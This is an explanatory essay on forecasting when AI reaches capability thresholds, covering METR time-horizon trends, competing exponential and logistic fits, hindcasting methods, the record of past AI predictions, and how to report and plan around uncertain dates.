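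### Whether every doubling is the same size

A straight trend line on a logarithmic chart treats the step from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated how hard each task was for the AIs from the pattern of successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

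The curve rises almost in a straight line over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a half-hour task was barely harder for the AIs than a two-minute one. An AI therefore needs only a small improvement to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger one to move it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the gain came from AIs whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes.

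The reanalysis suggests that the speed-up since 2023 does not come from models moving quickly through this flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's overall ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's published chart. METR's method assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, so it smooths over the flat stretch and tracks general ability on the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

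Extending an exponential trend in ability gives a date for month-long tasks only if difficulty keeps rising with length as it does across these 228 tasks, the longest of which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no prior reason to expect this. If a month-long task is hardly harder for an AI than a week-long one, the horizon will jump and the dates in the table are too late. One of the arguments for the accelerating curve behind *AI 2027* is similar. If long tasks are much harder, because they require memory of decisions made weeks before, the dates are too early.

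### The turning point that models passed

The most direct challenge to the exponential is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a Wharton School preprint dated 9 February 2026. It fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out.

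The two fits used the same data but different measures of error. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizons themselves. On the old tasks, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. Missing the first by 20% adds about 1 to the total squared error, while missing the second by 20% adds about 1,200. A curve fitted this way can be wrong about GPT-2 by a factor of ten and add almost nothing to the total, so the last few models determine its shape.

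In 2025 those models happened to lie close to a straight line. Their horizons were 56 minutes in February, 94 in April, 109 in July, 138 in August and 173 in November. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its turning point, so the fitting program placed the turning point in the middle of these values. But the five points don't show whether the trend is logistic or exponential, because an exponential drawn from the first value to the last gives 69, 99 and 112 minutes for the three in between, all within METR's intervals for those models.

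The logistic did fit better by its own standard, missing the horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR did not fit its curve to minimize errors in minutes, and the logistic has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits are not directly comparable.

They also gave a reason to expect a slowdown. In their account, an AI's ability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows a logistic curve. The first was past its turning point by November 2024, just after reasoning models appeared, and the second would reach its turning point in June 2026. They proved that a product of several such curves, with turning points spread out in time, looks roughly exponential until the last one levels off. This makes the old argument about stacked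 S-curves precise. But in the simplified case they proved, growth slows a little as each technology matures, whereas METR's doubling times have shortened.

METR objects to fitting a logistic curve to its data for two reasons. It has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when the curve is fitted only to its early, exponential-looking part. The second objection is correct, since a ceiling is not visible in early data, but it does not show that there is no ceiling.

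Later models ruled out this particular curve. A logistic's ceiling is twice its level at the turning point, and the leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at roughly three and a half hours. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and scored 289 minutes on the old tasks, but its interval included the ceiling. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6. Even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling.

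Ge and colleagues had written that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than make their own. Their two-technology account is harder to refute than the single curve, since a technology at its turning point in June 2026 would still have had a doubling ahead of it. But the fit that made the preprint famous failed almost at once because it discarded most of the information in six years of data, a flaw anyone could have seen beforehand.

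### The update of November 2026

METR replaced its ageing set of tasks in an update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

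The table shows the horizon each January projection gives for 20 November 2026, depending on where Opus 4.5's true horizon was within its interval. For comparison, a work week is 40 hours.

| Doubling time | From 170 minutes | From 320 minutes | From 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 10 hours | 19 hours | 44 hours |
| 131 days | 19 hours | 36 hours | 82 hours |
| 89 days | 47 hours | 89 hours | 202 hours |

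The middle slope comes closest if Opus 4.5 started at its central estimate. But the slow slope also gives about 40 hours if Opus 4.5 started near the top of its interval, and the fast slope comes close if it started at the bottom. The starting level was so uncertain that, even after a year of progress, we can't distinguish a doubling time of three months from one of six and a half months with a single reading.

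The fitted doubling time is better evidence because it draws on many models. It is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which lies between the 131 days METR found from 2023 onward and the 89 days it found from 2024 onward. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a work month is 2.1 doublings away and a work year is 5.6. AI would therefore reach a work month in about July 2027 and a work year in about July 2028, or somewhat earlier if the forecaster counts from the models' release dates. Both dates lie between the middle and fast projections made in January, a little closer to the middle. The slow projection, which put a work month in July 2028, now looks too late.

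If this pace continues, month-long software tasks will arrive two years before the date implied by the seven-month doubling time of 2025. But the new figure does not support a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. On such a curve, the doubling time should by now be shorter than January's 89 days, and the reported one is longer. The tasks and the data window have both changed since then, so this is only weak evidence against such a curve.

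Results were worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

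The models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Two ratings are too few to form a trend line, so a forecaster has no doubling time to extend. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

One likely reason for the gap is how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best when a program can check the answer immediately. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's original tasks are all easy to check. The doubling time that forecasters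 extrapolate may therefore come from the part of human work where AI is improving fastest.

### What a work month on the chart leaves out

Suppose that METR measured, without error, a horizon of 167 hours on 1 July 2027. An AI would then succeed half the time at self-contained software tasks that take a month for a skilled person who is new to them. METR warns against reading more into the measure. Its human times come from people new to the problem, like a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the project would often be much faster. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged their work as a whole instead of having a program check it.

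Other kinds of work may be far behind. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind, which would take three years at 3.6 months per doubling. In some fields the measure hardly works, because the time a person needs for a task is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the measure to understanding videos, which had this problem, and a later study that found the same for a broad range of economic tasks.

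*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own staff's work with horizons estimated for the same models from benchmark scores, all at 80% reliability. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. That is about five doublings, so at METR's pace real work would trail the chart by about a year and a half. The paper also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict, which suggests the delay is getting longer.

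The direction of Naam's ratio is more certain than its size. The benchmark horizons were converted from another index rather than measured by METR, and some of the tasks that staff gave the models may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But OpenAI also reported that its models do less well on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two with the highest scores on its index of capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

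The thresholds also don't correspond to what people do in a month or a year. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. Most employees do many shorter tasks rather than a single indivisible one that takes 2,000 hours, so an AI with a horizon of a few days might take over much of a job long before it reached the work-year threshold. Another AI could pass that threshold on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and still be unable to decide which project its employer should start next.

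## Testing a forecast date against past data and past forecasts

Nobody can check a crossing date before it arrives, but a forecaster can test the method behind it by running it on old data. Farmer and Lafond did this for costs in their hindcasts, comparing forecast prices with real ones. For a crossing date, the forecaster records the date each earlier fit would have given and checks whether the date changes as new data come in.

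### Rerunning a forecast from earlier years

The forecaster first fixes the threshold, the type of curve and the rule for choosing the data window. They then discard all measurements after some past year, fit the curve to the rest and record the date when it crosses the threshold. Repeating this with the cutoff moved forward a year at a time gives a list of dates. If the trend is exponential, the dates scatter around one year, and the scatter shrinks as the record grows. If the growth rate is changing, the dates drift earlier or later as the cutoff advances.

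A valid hindcast uses only what people knew on the date it forecasts from. Starting the fit in 2024 because the trend bent there uses knowledge that nobody had in 2024. Revised measurements cause the same problem. For example, a hindcast from 2023 should not use METR's later revision of the first GPT-4's time horizon.

The table shows two invented quantities that were both 25 doublings below their threshold in 2000. Every five years, a forecaster projects each quantity forward at its pace over the previous five years.

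| Data end in | Slowing: doublings in last five years | Doublings left | Crossing date | Speeding up: doublings in last five years | Doublings left | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5 | 20 | 2025 | 2 | 23 | 2062 |
| 2010 | 4 | 16 | 2030 | 3 | 20 | 2043 |
| 2015 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 2035 | 4 | 16 | 2035 |
| 2020 | 2.6 | 10.2 | 2040 | 5 | 11 | 2031 |

In 2015 both forecasts give 2035. They differ in the dates they gave in earlier years, because one forecast's date gets a year later every year while the other's gets closer.

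The slowing quantity follows a Gompertz curve whose ceiling is exactly at the threshold. It closes a fifth of the remaining gap every five years, so it never reaches the threshold. The forecast date would recede more slowly and eventually settle if the ceiling were higher, and would recede by more than a year per year if it were lower. A forecaster who sees the date recede by about a year per year can't yet tell whether the ceiling is just above or just below the threshold, but has good reason to stop quoting the date.

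All the forecasts for the other quantity gave dates that were too late. If it keeps adding one extra doubling every five years, it will cross the threshold in 2028. A forecast date that moves earlier means the growth rate is rising, but the curve need not reach infinity at a finite date, and this one doesn't.

Slowing growth delays distant forecast dates more than near ones. If the growth rate falls by a fraction f each year and the threshold is w years away, the forecast date moves later by about f × w years per year. A growth rate that falls by 5% a year is therefore enough to keep an event 20 years away, while keeping an event five years away would take a fall of 20% a year.

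A long data window can make a single change of pace look like a continuing one. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years until 2010 and every year after that, and the threshold is 30 doublings above its level in 2000. A forecaster who averages over the whole record predicts that the quantity will reach the threshold in 2060 using data up to 2010, in 2045 using data up to 2015, and in 2040 using data up to 2020. A forecaster who uses only the last five years of data each time predicts 2060, 2035 and 2035. Comparing the two sets of dates shows that the pace changed once and then held.

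A forecast date that stays the same as new data arrives may still be wrong, because the trend can break later. A harder test uses thresholds that the quantity has already crossed. To check a forecast that reaches ten doublings ahead, the forecaster cuts off the data at past points after which the quantity doubled ten times, extends the trend from each cutoff, and compares the predicted crossing dates with the real ones. Short records contain very few non-overlapping stretches of that length.

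Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ran a simple hindcast on AI. They combined results from 38 tests into a capability score for each of 179 models, cut the data at the start of September 2024 and extended the trend line from there. The extended line slightly underestimated the capability of the next year's models. They chose that date as a hard test, since models trained to reason step by step appeared just after it.

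A small miss after one year can mean a large error in a distant date. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line whose slope could change once, the change came in April 2024, and the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. They projected a gain of 1.65 points over the following three years, which would take 4.7 years at the old slope and 2.4 at the new one. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also detected a speed-up in 38% of the simulated histories that had none, so a forecaster who revised the date after every detection would often be responding to a false alarm.

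### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Most published dates for AI did not come from a fitted curve, so nobody can rerun them on old data. But people have been predicting AI long enough to compare one decade's predictions with those of the next. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI.

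Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to the year in which the predictor expected human-level AI. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given a 50% chance if it included probabilities, and the median if it came from a group. If someone had predicted a slightly weaker AI or a superhuman one, he kept the date unchanged. He and Sotala classed people who worked in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development, as experts, and journalists, other writers and amateurs as non-experts.

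Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread in much the same way. People in different decades therefore kept choosing the same distance, so a typical date moved about a year later each year, like the date for the slowing quantity in the table. One explanation is that 20 years is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their career.

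Armstrong and Sotala called this clustering weak evidence, and about two-thirds of the experts made predictions outside it. The experts often disagreed by fifty years, which is stronger evidence against them. The sample also favours people who made public predictions. The database counts a 1970s survey of computer scientists by Donald Michie as one prediction, although the survey suggests that most of the field did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

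They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, a popular suspicion that people predict a technology that would save them from death will arrive just before the end of their own lives. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates fell near each colleague's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly later named the law after her and the writer Joel Garreau.

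Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after it, about nine would have fallen there, so the Maes-Garreau law fails as a general rule. The test was broader than Maes's observation, since many people who predict human-level AI do not expect it to save them from death. A reader can still ask whether an individual forecaster's date fits the pattern, as Schmidhuber did about his own.

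Research on expert judgement better explains the poor record. Experts do well on repeated tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right, but people predicting when AI will arrive get no such feedback. In other fields, simple models often predict better than the experts who supplied their criteria. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by Armstrong and two co-authors, reached a similar conclusion from five case studies. But a model can also leave out the hard part of the problem. Armstrong and Sotala objected that forecasts of the type "Moore's law, hence AI" rarely show that more computing power is enough to produce AI without new insight.

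### Forecasts that events overtook

Most recent errors have been in the other direction. In January 2026, for example, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours, which soon looked too low. In her March post *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised this a little because the pace might recently have increased.

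Claude Opus 4.6's results on long tasks impressed her more than its estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR's set had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She also wrote that she no longer saw a solid trend she could extend to rule out full automation of AI research soon, though she gave it only about a 10% chance of happening in 2026.

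METR's update of November 2026 put recent models at about 40 hours, or a work week. The first forecast was therefore too low and the second looks too high, although METR has changed the tasks and the year has a few weeks left. Extending the faster trend, a doubling every four months, from Opus 4.5's five hours gives just under 50 hours at the end of December. Cotra had considered this trend, which was the right one, but adjusted only slightly towards it.

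Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself against 18 months of progress. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
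| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
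| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

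Most of these misses probably have one cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. The misses in the rows on mathematics, programming and time horizons are therefore closer to one error than to several independent ones. He also already knew the results when he chose which forecasts to discuss.

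A survey of forecasts for 2025 alone shows less underestimation. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Lifland and Kokotajlo note that respondents expected 88% and the best model got 81%. An earlier study, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, found that forecasters underestimated progress on three other tests. Forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, but it is an overstatement to say that "almost everyone" has done so.

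### Whether the plain trend beat the experts

On these short-range questions, extending the recent trend would often have been more accurate than the forecasts of experts who adjusted it. Adjusting the trend upward failed as well. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by then. GPT-5 had just scored a little over two hours. He concluded that AI matching people before 2029 had become substantially less likely, but progress sped up again a few months later.

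A forecaster has to choose which trend to extend before knowing which will last. In July, Wiblin (2026) calculated in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing 85-fold a year over five and a half months. If that growth continued from May's yearly rate of $47 billion, Anthropic's revenue would equal the entire world's output in early 2028. Wiblin offered this as a naive extrapolation, and it soon proved too high. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning at a yearly rate of about $65 billion in September, whereas the trend required more than $200 billion. Extending the growth between May and September instead, about 2.6-fold a year, moves the date to around 2034.

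Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, a date that has nearly arrived. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically level with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best AI systems in a forecasting tournament. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance, but four of them each beat every AI.

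That is a good result for the trend line, and it leaves a year for AI to pull clearly ahead. But the same tournament's earlier scores would have given no date, because the gap was widening. The AI team trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 in the next three quarters. A straight line through these four scores has the gap growing by 3.5 points each quarter. In the next result that Wilson lists, for spring 2026, the AI team trailed by only 1.25 points.

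A forecast's accuracy over a year or two is weak evidence for a date many doublings away. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and the threshold is 15 doublings ahead. At a constant pace, it crosses the threshold in five years. It crosses after 7.2 years if each doubling takes 5% longer than the last, and after 3.6 years if each takes 5% less time. After the first year, the slowing curve is only about 10% below the steady one, and the accelerating curve is about 13% above it. METR's error margins are much wider than that, so a forecast based on any of the three curves would appear to have been right.

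The event may also differ from anything a benchmark measures. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that no forecast of artificial general intelligence has come due, so nobody has a track record on that question. A forecaster who reliably predicts next year's test scores may still be unreliable about when AI will match people in general.

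### How to report a date

A forecaster who reports a date should first define a threshold that other people can check. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to propose a more specific version of this forecast before assessing it. The forecast period has now begun. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, but the forecast includes no test that would settle whether AI has reached the same level in biology or engineering.

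A forecast could define the threshold more precisely as a published METR 50% time horizon of 167 hours, a work month, on the tasks METR introduced in November 2026. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours on 20 November and shows when it would reach 167 hours at each available doubling time.

| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Date of a work month | Expected horizon on 30 June 2027 |
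|---|---|---|---|
| Data from 2019 | 196 days | December 2027 | 88 hours |
| Data from 2023 | 131 days | August 2027 | 129 hours |
| November 2026 update | 110 days | July 2027 | 162 hours |
| Data from 2024 | 89 days | May 2027 | 225 hours |

Readers can use the last column to see in advance which results would change the forecast. If the leading models are still well below 88 hours at the end of June, progress is slower than even the oldest data window implies, and the forecaster should move the date later. If they are well above 225 hours, the forecaster should move it earlier. Because single readings are so uncertain, the forecaster should wait for similar results from several models before changing the date.

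The report should also show more than one type of curve. The choice of curve hardly matters for the work month, which is only two doublings away. A work year is 5.6 doublings away, and a steady 110-day doubling time gives a date of August 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the date is March 2028, and if each takes 10% longer, it is January 2029.

The forecaster still has to turn the table of dates into a distribution, with a probability for each period and for the event never happening. The model's own range is usually too narrow to use as that distribution. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead cut these to 60% and 80% to allow for whatever the model had left out. The corrections are rough, but readers can see how large they are. Kokotajlo became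 slightly more confident instead, because three methods of extrapolation gave similar dates. That agreement deserves limited weight, since the same people had guessed the inputs to all three.

The forecaster must also state the conditions under which the trend should hold. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about this. It had implied in its documents that its dates allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. It now gives dates on the stated assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Without that statement, a delay caused by a new law would look like a forecasting error.

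A report on a changed forecast should separate new evidence from new definitions. Kokotajlo and colleagues did this in early 2026, when Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's moved by a similar amount. They listed the faster doubling time separately from Kokotajlo's lower threshold, because he had lowered it after changing his mind about what the event requires.

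A forecaster who has published a whole trajectory can use later results to revise the date. If events move at a fraction p of the predicted pace, a wait of w years from publication becomes w/p. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI advancing from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of that pace, the same progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the calculated pace depends on having recorded the forecast correctly. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

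### Planning around an uncertain date

A rough date can be enough to act on. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without agreeing on their likelihood. They suggest deciding in advance which signals would trigger a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* argues that the exact date matters little for decisions, but that a large change in the chance of upheaval within a few years can matter a lot.

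Dates can also help people coordinate. The chip industry built its shared roadmaps around Moore's law, and Moore himself called it more or less a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. This helps with planning but makes the trend harder to test, since a trend that holds partly because people believe in it will pass every hindcast until they stop believing.

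False precision does the most harm when preparation takes years. Suppose a government needs until 2032 to retrain workers, and a forecaster says that machines will take over their jobs in 2036. The government appears to have four years to spare. But if the forecaster's full estimate is a normal distribution centred on 2036 with a standard deviation of six years, there is a 25% chance that machines take over the jobs before the retraining is finished. That risk might lead the government to start with the most exposed workers or pay for a faster programme, but it can't see the risk from a single date.

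People who follow a single date also have to change their plans each time it moves. In 2025 many forecasters pushed their dates later, and Wiblin recorded a video explaining why. By the time the video came out, the same forecasters were moving their dates earlier again. Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities had been rising at the same fast pace since September 2024.
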